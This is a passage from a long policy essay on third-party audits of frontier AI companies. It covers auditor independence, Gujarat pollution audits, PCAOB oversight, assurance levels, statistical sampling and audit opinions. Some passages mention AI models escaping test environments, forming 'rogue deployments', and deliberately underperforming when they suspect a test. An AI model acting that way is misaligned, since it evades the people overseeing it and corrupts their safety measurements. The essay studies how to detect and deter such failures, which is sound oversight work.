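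Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The point about authority is right, but it applies to any auditor working under a voluntary accord. The importance of the social ties is harder to judge. METR disclosed them, and the people who know how to investigate an escaped model mostly know each other, but a reader of its reports still can't tell whether friendship softened a particular sentence.

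Ordinary business ties can also compromise an auditor's independence. The open letter's signatories would bar evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the company they evaluate. That would probably exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, because the two announced a large partnership in December 2025 under which Accenture sells and deploys Anthropic's models. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so it would be a poor judge of whether monitoring worked at a company that used Watcher.

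### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

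Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half to a new system for two years. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
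- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

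To test whether auditors in the old system reported honestly, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants that had stayed in it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, where readings would attract least attention, while the colleges put only 19% there.

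The prices also indicate that some auditors were not taking samples. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples. An honest auditor could hardly compete at that price. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor of technology companies makes much the same point about the White House accord, arguing that auditors who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't if there are no rules for auditors.

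The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5 readings in 100. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the improvement held when researchers compared the same firm's work under each, so better auditors joining the experiment cannot explain the result. The plants' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

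### How much of this applies to AI

The finding that the same firms behaved differently under different arrangements is the most applicable to frontier AI, because it suggests that the arrangement contributed more to false reports than the auditors' character did. Another lesson is that certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion, all in place in Gujarat before the experiment, did not prevent false reports while plants could shop around for an auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

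Repeat checks could work well for some AI controls. A second team can rerun a hacking test on a saved copy of the model, or time another emergency stop. If an auditor skewed ten results and each had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the second team would have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of them. With only six companies, repeating a fifth of whole audits would mean about one a year, so repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit makes more sense.

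Other parts of an AI audit don't produce a measurement comparable to a pollution reading. Two honest teams can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, and paying them to agree would only teach each team to guess the other's opinion. A compromised AI auditor is also more likely to accept a narrow scope that leaves out a problematic system than to invent a number. Repeating the auditor's tests would not reveal this omission, so the second team would have to review what the first chose to examine.

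The regulator in Gujarat also punished plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them. Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced their emissions because they expected the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings, to get more reliable reports. The accord doesn't set penalties for what an honest audit finds, so even a very good system for choosing auditors might give the public better information without changing what companies do.

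The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so a standards body that adopts only one can't expect the full effect. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay achieves little if nobody rechecks the work, since a plant can still offer a bribe. And if the plant chooses the auditor, rechecking does little because a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

### Taking the choice away from the company

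For AI, the first change should be to have someone other than the audited company choose the auditor. Suppose a standards body has approved five audit teams, and Alder, the large hypothetical company with the popular chatbot, is due for an audit. One team has a consulting contract with Alder, and another's leader still holds Alder shares, so the body excludes both and draws one of the other three by lot. Alder can object for a stated reason, such as a team's work for a direct rival, but it can't name a replacement. Alder and its competitors should not control the standards body's board.

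If fees are pooled, an auditor's income no longer depends on the particular company it audits. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding, including insurers, business customers in high-risk fields, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but do not choose among them because there is little evidence on how well each works. A levy would cost the industry little. If the companies covered had combined revenue of $50 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million, enough to employ 100 auditors at $500,000 each, including overheads.

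When auditors rotate, a new one may need months to learn how a company's systems fit together. Rotation also requires enough auditors to rotate. After Enron, three former chairmen of the SEC urged Congress to make listed companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. A reasonable version for AI would change the lead auditor every three years, have the old and new teams overlap for a few months, and let specialists stay longer.

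People often move between these organisations, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. A cooling-off period would keep that person away from audits of Anthropic for a year or two. If that would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do a specific technical job on a larger audit without leading it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company being audited and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly, so a strict ban would affect some of them for years.

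Auditors could start disclosing their funding now. A public register could list each auditor's income from AI companies, its staff's shareholdings and former employers, and any other business it does with the client. Readers could then compare an auditor that gets 2% of its income from a client with one that gets 60%, although disclosure wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

The remaining remedy is a consortium of auditors with different expertise. An accounting firm might lead Alder's audit and check the logs and the on-call rota, while METR judges the hacking tests and SecureBio the biological ones. Each member might assume that another has checked the supplier's test environment, so the lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole report, sign it by name, and attach a list of who examined each control. The open letter's signatories would also let evaluators publish their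 disagreements, which helps when a specialist thinks the lead has been too lenient.

### Accrediting auditors

Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, certified Anthropic against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body had already found Schellman competent to issue such certificates. Auditors of dangerous capabilities or of the containment of a model under test cannot be accredited in this way, because there is not yet a common standard to assess them against.

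Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. Applicants would first show a basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or capability evaluation. People without accreditation could learn the job by working on audits in a limited role. Some states are moving in the same direction. California is setting up a register of AI auditors and Virginia is studying a licence for them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

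A written exam would test only part of an auditor's ability, so the accrediting body could build a mock company, plant 20 faults in its records and systems, and pass any team that finds at least 16. If the faults are about equally hard to find, a team that typically spots 90% of them would pass about 96% of the time, and one that spots 60% about 5% of the time. The body should also give two teams the same evidence and compare their verdicts, because a requirement that seems checkable on paper may not be checkable in practice.

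The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would certify auditors, which would recreate the conflict of interest between auditors and their clients. An auditor who offends one client ordinarily loses only that contract, but she could lose the whole market if her clients jointly controlled certification. A body that the audited companies do not run should therefore accredit auditors, even if those companies write the technical standard.

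### The auditor of auditors

American accounting faced this problem in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The profession had largely supervised itself until then. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

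The PCAOB is a private non-profit whose members the SEC appoints. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing a company listed in the United States. Under the act, the board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and ask whether the evidence supported the conclusion. They also examine how the firm trains its staff, assigns them and checks their work. The board can fine a firm, order changes, bar an individual or cancel the firm's registration, which ends its business with listed companies. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after staff there had shared answers to training exams for years. (The mock company for AI auditors would need new faults each time.)

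More than 20 years of inspections have not made audits reliably good. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately look at riskier ones. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, so clients may never hear of them.

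The inspectors have had conflicts too. Between 2015 and 2017, former board employees hired by KPMG and others still working at the board helped people at KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The board also depends on politicians for its survival. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the final law did not include that provision.

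Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, with power to inspect them, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. It would have several sources of funding, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. More than one government would be able to appoint and remove board members. Inspectors could have a separate team repeat an audit with the same access as the original auditors, which goes further than reading the working papers. The KPMG affair suggests that inspectors should also have to wait a year or two before joining a firm they have inspected, and that very few people should know in advance which audits will be inspected.

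Such a body probably needs a law to give it real power. Until then, philanthropists and insurers could pay for an independent group to grade published audits, as Brundage and colleagues also suggest. A bad grade would make it harder for a company to promote its choice of auditor, though it could not stop the auditor from working.

### Whether there are enough auditors

All these rules depend on having auditors to choose from, and there are few. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that even California will need to strengthen its network of evaluators and assessors. Requiring audits before enough competent people exist could lead to many cheap, shallow audits, much as happened in Gujarat.

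Most of an audit does not require a frontier specialist. Suppose the six signatories each need a team of 20, and the field has 300 specialists. Filling all 120 positions with specialists would take 40% of them. If each team needs only five, and security auditors and accountants check the credentials, logs, staffing and drills, the audits would take 10%. Companies already hire security auditors for similar work, although methods for checking the protection of model weights are much less mature. Universities could supply more people, since many researchers and graduate students have the technical skills and would welcome the income.

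Pay and legal risk could still keep good people out of auditing. AI companies can outbid a non-profit for almost anyone, and because one lawsuit over an honest report could bankrupt a small auditor, it might refuse to audit the most dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who follow accepted practice in good faith, provided that victims still have someone to sue.

Stricter independence rules will make the shortage worse at first. If a two-year cooling-off period excluded 60 of the 300 specialists and a ban on shareholdings excluded another 60, 180 would remain. That is still six times the 30 the teams need, but those 180 may include only two or three people who can judge a particular biological test. In such cases, an accrediting body could grant exceptions to named people, publish the reason for each, and let each exception lapse after a year so that it has to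 look for somebody else.

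## Carrying out the audit

Alder, the hypothetical company with the popular chatbot, now has an audit team that it did not choose. An accounting firm leads the team, which includes specialists in hacking and biology. On the first morning, Alder's managers offer the team a room, a list of contacts and a demonstration of the chatbot. If the team audits only the chatbot, its report could be accurate but miss the stronger model that Alder's own engineers use.

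### Scope and criteria

The chatbot is the easiest part of Alder to audit because it is public and Alder has spent years polishing it. A company like Alder also has research models, special versions for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it were the whole, and they describe four ways of making this mistake:

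- The auditor examines the best-behaved model and overlooks a riskier one.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the results no longer describe the system in use.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does harm as an agent on a long task.
- The company guards its public service well but leaves its stored weights exposed.

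The team therefore starts by asking for a list of every model, internal tool, test environment and supplier. It compares the list with Alder's payment and computing records to find omissions, which are of particular interest. It then writes down what it will examine, what it will leave out, and why.

The team and Alder also need to agree in advance on what counts as a failure. For example, if the standard requires staff to review every outgoing connection within an hour, they need to decide whether one late review in three months fails the company, or only a rate above 1%. This is much easier to settle before anyone knows the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their methods before testing, as many scientists do, but would let auditors widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

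### The company's own rules or a common standard

Until a common standard exists, the auditor will probably have to audit Alder against its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how an outsider could carry out a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework. The paper leaves the question of whether the framework is good enough to a separate "adequacy review".

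Someone first has to turn the framework's vaguer commitments into specific controls. In one of the paper's examples, a company aims to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. Five controls might support this aim, including two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls for each aim. This saves time, but if one of the five controls doesn't exist and the reviewer tests two, she has only a 40% chance of noticing.

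The paper describes versions of the audit that vary in cost and thoroughness. In the cheapest, a big accounting firm grades the commitments as they stand, using sources such as organisation charts and board minutes. In the most thorough, accountants and subject experts examine everything up to the live systems once a year, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

An audit against a common standard would use most of the same methods as a compliance review, but someone other than the company would write the controls. In a compliance review, the company or a firm it hires turns the framework into controls beforehand, so a lax company could write easy ones. With a common standard, every auditor tests the same things, and a company that fails can't change the rule in order to pass.

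A common standard may require less than a careful company has promised. Suppose the standard allows an hour for each review, Alder has promised its customers 20 minutes, and its staff take 40 minutes. Alder meets the standard but breaks its promise. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check both, which seems right because customers may be relying on the promise.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

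Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | What the auditor takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | One AI system and the decisions about it | Most of what the company says about itself, including how it trained the model |
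| 2: Moderate | Several months or more | A partial view inside the model; samples of training logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews in several departments | One or more systems, and the company's practices more broadly | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: High | Several years | Full access to models and training data; any employee, process or decision; continuous monitoring | The whole company by default | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
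| 4: Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering, inspections of hardware, and visits at short notice | The whole company, including anything it might be hiding | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, she might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure. At level 3, she might confirm that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

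The September accord asks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A level 1 audit cannot really answer this, because it does not detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice. Answering it requires a level 2 audit, which takes months.

Audits cost more at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Computing alone can be expensive. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI paid for them.

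In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1. Most outside evaluators then had the same access as ordinary customers. Those with more access typically had only a few weeks with a model and a limited set of internal documents, and had to take the company's word on important points. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and the paper counts it among the first level 1 audits. The paper recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and suggested it could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

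Levels 3 and 4 depend on technology that is not ready. To rule out a secret training run, for example, an auditor has to account for the company's computing. Suppose Alder's data centres could have performed 10²⁷ operations in three months, and its logs cover 90% of them. The remaining 10% is 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. The machines may have been idle or under repair, or Alder may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed. To tell which, the auditor would need much more precise records that Alder could not forge.

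At level 4, auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. They would have to check the chips for tampering, which would mean destroying a few. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose the hacking specialist gives Alder's public chatbot the standard's 200 hacking tasks. It refuses nearly all of them and solves three. She learns that the filters stop straightforward requests, but she learns almost nothing about what the model can do. She then gets a version that Alder has not trained to refuse, with the filters off, and it solves 74. With better tools and some extra training on similar tasks, it solves 91, which is above the threshold of 87.

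Apart from the extra training, the auditor has had only black-box access, which lets her send requests and study the answers. This can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, because a cleverer request might have worked. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its chain of thought, where she might read that it suspected a test and stopped trying. White-box access covers the weights and all the activity inside the model, which specialists can use to look for underperformance that doesn't appear in its chain of thought.

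Access to internals can also help the team confirm that it is auditing the same model customers use. The specialist can compute a statistical signature of the model she tested and compare it with the signature of the customers' model. Without this check, Alder could submit a safer version for the audit.

The audit team also needs Alder's records, because these tests don't show what its staff did about the danger. Training logs give the date of each saved copy, so the auditor can work out when the fortnightly hacking test was due. Computing records may reveal models that are missing from the list. Governance records, such as release checklists, approval emails and board minutes, show who saw the scores and what they decided. An auditor who had complete access to the model but none to these records might prove that the model is dangerous without learning that a manager had known for a month.

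### Protecting secrets on both sides

Alder has good reason to worry about what the auditors might leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Attackers also target auditors themselves. In two incidents that METR disclosed in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a firm holding the secrets of six frontier companies would attract more determined attackers.

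The usual protection for documents is an on-site reading room. Alder could put its full safety case and training records on an offline computer that doesn't allow copying, in a locked room at its offices. An escort would bring the auditors in, they would leave their phones outside, and the computer would record every file they opened. Two named auditors would read the most sensitive documents and tell the rest of the team only what it needed to know. Companies use similar "clean rooms" and "clean teams" when one is considering buying another.

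A reading room slows the work down because the auditors can't search the files with their own software. It also gives Alder some control over what the auditors take away. If the company's lawyers inspect the auditors' notes before releasing them, they could remove embarrassing facts along with trade secrets. The access agreement should therefore list the kinds of information Alder may remove, and somebody outside the company should settle disputes within days. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors can.

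The auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because Alder could train its next model on them. Alder should agree not to keep or study anything the auditors type. A more ambitious solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip where the model can answer the questions without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

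### The access companies have given

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the terms on which eight companies let outsiders test their 2025 models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned no such tests. The table covers the other five.

| Company and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access to the model | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
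| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | No filters or training to refuse | Company approves findings from tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters off | Google's staff rate the harms and write the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Over five weeks | No filters or training to refuse | Company reviews and may redact |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early versions, through an interface | Company reviews and may redact |
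| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | No filters or training to refuse | No approval needed after release |

Three of the five companies let evaluators test a model without its refusal training, which is useful. None reported sharing a model's internal activity, which the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example of what evaluators might need. xAI's outside tests finished before the model went into wide use inside the company, but OpenAI's finished afterwards, too late to prevent harm from that use.

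In 2025 the companies largely decided these matters for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members bringing in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and acknowledges that their aims and methods differ. Brundage and colleagues report that, as a result, evaluators ran into tight limits on the number of requests, bugs that appeared only after hours of testing, and models that changed halfway through an evaluation.

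Access improved considerably in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw chain of thought, and see private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR needed this access, which public products don't provide, to conclude that the companies' own agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

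The companies still had much power over the exercise. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began in October, goes further by giving METR's team company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can redact information in categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic presents this access as a substitute for publishing information that could help rivals or criminals.

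METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early idea of how well the substitute works. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is better as long as METR is independent. METR's access looks like level 2 or higher, but one study of how much AI is speeding up research is much narrower than an audit of the company.

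### Documents and interviews

Once access is settled, the team at Alder reads before it tests anything. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, help a reviewer check that a process exists. Operational sources, such as interviews and walkthroughs, show how people carry it out. Technical sources, such as system logs, come from the models and the infrastructure around them.

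The most useful findings often come from comparing one tier with another. Alder's handbook allows the engineer on duty to stop any run without asking permission, and the rota shows that someone is always on duty. But when the auditor asks the engineer on duty what she would do about a severe alert, she gives an answer that isn't in any of the documents. She would ring the head of research first, because the last person who stopped a big training run had to explain himself to a vice-president.

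Not every engineer would be so frank. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons employees censor themselves, including fear of retaliation, doubt that anything will change, and worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. An engineer with Alder shares also has a financial reason to keep quiet, since she could lose a lot of money if the audit delays a release. The auditor should choose whom to interview, see them alone, and get Alder to confirm in writing that its confidentiality agreements do not apply to the audit. She should also interview the whole night team, because if she sees only two of its members, their manager will easily guess who complained.

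Written questions are a useful supplement because the answers leave a precise record, though they also give a company time to choose its words. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared five passages it had removed from the public version.

### Testing controls on a sample

Alder's network equipment recorded 40,000 outgoing connections from test environments between July and September. The auditor can't trace all of them by hand, so she picks 60 at random and finds that staff reviewed every one within an hour. This is encouraging, but staff may have been late on some of the connections she didn't pick.

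To find out how many, she can calculate how likely her result would be at different failure rates. If staff were late 10% of the time, each random case would have a 90% chance of being on time, and the chance of 60 in a row would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. She can safely rule out that rate. If they were late 4% of the time, the chance would be 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9%, which is too high for her to rule out that rate.

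Auditors often draw the line at 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The highest failure rate she can't rule out is the value of *p* that solves this equation:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Finding no late reviews in 60 cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.9%, or about 1,960 late reviews among the 40,000. If she checks 300 cases and finds no failures, the limit falls to 1%, or about 400 late reviews. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this limit, giving 5% for 60 cases and 1% for 300.

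One late review among the 60 would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%. The auditor should fix the sample size before she starts. Otherwise, she could be tempted to stop while the results look good or to keep going until they do.

### When a clean sample proves little

A limit of 1% may be good enough for late reviews, most of which do no harm, but it is too loose for escaped models, because a single escape can do a lot of harm. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. An auditor who relied on that sample would almost certainly have missed all three incidents and correctly reported a failure rate below 1%.

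Even a larger sample can't rule out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, an auditor would need to check about 30,000 runs and find no failures. A company whose agents complete a million runs a day could meet that standard and still have almost 100 failures every day.

The odds are even worse against people who are trying to cause a failure. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, someone who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent.

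The calculation also assumes that every case had the same chance of selection. Suppose 2,000 of Alder's 40,000 connections came from a supplier's test environment where nobody reviews anything, and Alder leaves them off the list it gives the auditor. The true failure rate is at least 5%, but she could check 300 cases from that list, or all 38,000, without finding any of the supplier's failures, so a bigger sample would only make her more confident in the wrong answer. She would have a similar problem if Alder picked the cases, or if all the late reviews happened at weekends and she sampled only weekdays.

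The auditor can avoid some of these problems by drawing cases from records that the reviewing team doesn't control, and by sampling nights, weekends and suppliers separately. Software can search every record for known signs of trouble, though it may miss some. For failures too rare to find in the records, she can stage an escape without warning and see who responds. For the worst failures, she has to examine how strong the barriers are, because a clean history is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in ten years.

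### Testing the models

While the accountants sample the logs, the specialists test the models. The Frontier Model Forum describes three purposes for outside testing: confirming the company's own results, trying different methods, and supplying expertise that the company lacks. The specialists can reduce the work of confirming results by rerunning only the tests whose results were close to a threshold.

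Suppose Alder reported a score of 85 on the hacking test, just under the threshold of 87, and the specialists get 91 with fresh tasks. Each score typically varies by about seven points, so the gap could easily be chance and doesn't show that Alder did anything wrong. But the model could still be above the threshold, so the specialists should run several hundred more tasks to find out.

A rerun will repeat any flaw in the original test, so the specialists also need to check whether the hacking tasks resemble real attacks or only reward skill at puzzles, and then attack the model with their own methods. They should give the model the same tools and permissions that Alder's agents have in daily use. They can also hide distinctive made-up phrases in their test questions. If Alder's next model can complete those phrases, Alder has probably trained it on the test.

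These methods may soon become inadequate. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor bound by contract to last year's test could miss an ability that appeared this year, so the contract should let the specialists substitute a better test.

### Corrections and conclusion

Before reaching a conclusion, the lead auditor sends Alder a draft of the facts. According to the draft, staff took just over eight hours to stop a run after a severe alert in November. Alder points out that the alert system uses California time and the stop system uses Greenwich time, so staff actually took four minutes. The auditor checks both clocks and corrects the draft.

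Alder also asks her to delete a finding about shared passwords because it fixed the problem last week. The finding is accurate for the period she audited, so she keeps it and adds the date of the fix.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct errors and add evidence only at set points in the audit, and keeping a record of each objection and the auditor's response. For its four-company report, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research: the original, and an update that reflected changes Anthropic was expected to make to its report. An appendix explained the differences. Publishing both versions makes it easier for readers to tell whether a company improved its argument or a reviewer softened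 a judgement.

The lead auditor then decides whether Alder met each requirement, failed to meet it, or gave her too little evidence to tell. Without the last option, a team that ran out of time would have to guess, and a company could benefit from handing over its documents slowly.

Her overall conclusion must not go beyond the evidence. After a level 2 audit with a clean sample of 300, she could conclude with 95% confidence that Alder's staff reviewed at least 99% of the recorded connections on time between July and September. She could add that an engineer on the night shift would not stop a large run without permission, even if the handbook allows it, and that the team had assumed Alder's list of models was complete.

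## Reporting the findings and getting faults fixed

Alder's auditor can now report on each requirement separately, but Alder's directors and customers also want to know whether the company met the standard overall. Financial auditors answer such questions with one of four set opinions, which readers can compare across companies and years.

### Clean, qualified, adverse or none

A clean opinion means the auditor had enough evidence and found nothing seriously wrong. The choice among the other three opinions depends on the kind of problem and how far it spreads.

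| Problem | In one area | Throughout the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor found serious faults | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | No opinion |

A qualified opinion means that the company complied apart from a stated exception, such as one supplier's test environment. An adverse opinion means that the company as a whole did not comply. The SEC generally refuses a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor gave an adverse opinion or no opinion on them. An AI standard would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a company could avoid an adverse opinion by withholding documents from the auditor.

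The wording also depends on how much evidence the auditor had. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires sufficient evidence, from the weaker "limited assurance". An accountant typically writes that the company complied if she has reasonable assurance, but only that she found nothing to suggest otherwise if her assurance is limited. A company could easily blur the two in a press release, so the opinion should begin with its assurance level.

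### When one fault is enough

Financial auditors qualify an opinion over an error only if it is material, meaning it could reasonably change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. A common starting point for the threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit. A percentage works badly for safety because faults differ so much in the harm they could do.

Suppose 1,000 late connection reviews each carry a one in a million chance of letting through $1 million of damage, for a combined expected cost of $1,000. A stop mechanism that fails at night might have a one in 1,000 chance of leading to $10 billion of damage this year, for an expected cost of $10 million. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the second fault would still be worse if the estimates were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

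Large American listed companies also have an audit of their internal controls over accounting, which is a better template for AI. There, a "material weakness" is a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting through unnoticed. A single material weakness leads to an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are correct. A safety standard could call a fault material if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a model does serious harm before anyone stops it.

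Small faults can also be material in combination. A thousand late reviews scattered over three months are a nuisance, but if they all fell at weekends, a model might go unwatched for two days a week. A shared password, a slow alert and a missing entry in the list of model copies might each be minor but together give a model a clear way to escape. The auditor should consider whether several faults could contribute to the same incident.

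### Who reads the report

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, a regulator. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company publishes its own summary, the auditor would attest that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle arguments about redactions.

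Alder's public summary might report that the company met 41 of 46 requirements, failed three and gave too little evidence on two, and that one of the failures was material. It could add that four passages of the full report are withheld from the public, three for security and one to protect a trade secret. That would partly answer the suspicion, which Homewood and colleagues anticipate, that companies use redactions to hide unflattering findings.

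There are arguments for publishing less. An attacker who read that Alder's night staff can't stop a run would know when to strike. Homewood and colleagues expect employees and managers to be more open with a reviewer whose work stays confidential. A report can also create legal trouble, because evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its plant reviews confidential, although a plant can disclose that a review took place.

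But nuclear plants also answer to government inspectors who can shut them down. American frontier companies have no equivalent, so a confidential audit would leave the public relying mostly on the company's word. Publishing the findings also gives a company a stronger reason to fix its faults and helps other companies find theirs. Anthropic, for example, found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure.

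Delaying publication of the details would deal with much of the security problem. Google's Project Zero generally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw it has found before it publishes the details. An AI company could publish the number and severity of its faults immediately, and describe each one after the repair or after 90 days, whichever came first. The arbitrator could allow longer for a fault that would put outsiders in danger.

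The loss of candour is harder to avoid. Describing staff only by role helps, but not much in a small night team. Some loss is probably worth accepting, because a very frank report that only the company reads may change nothing.

### How long a finding lasts

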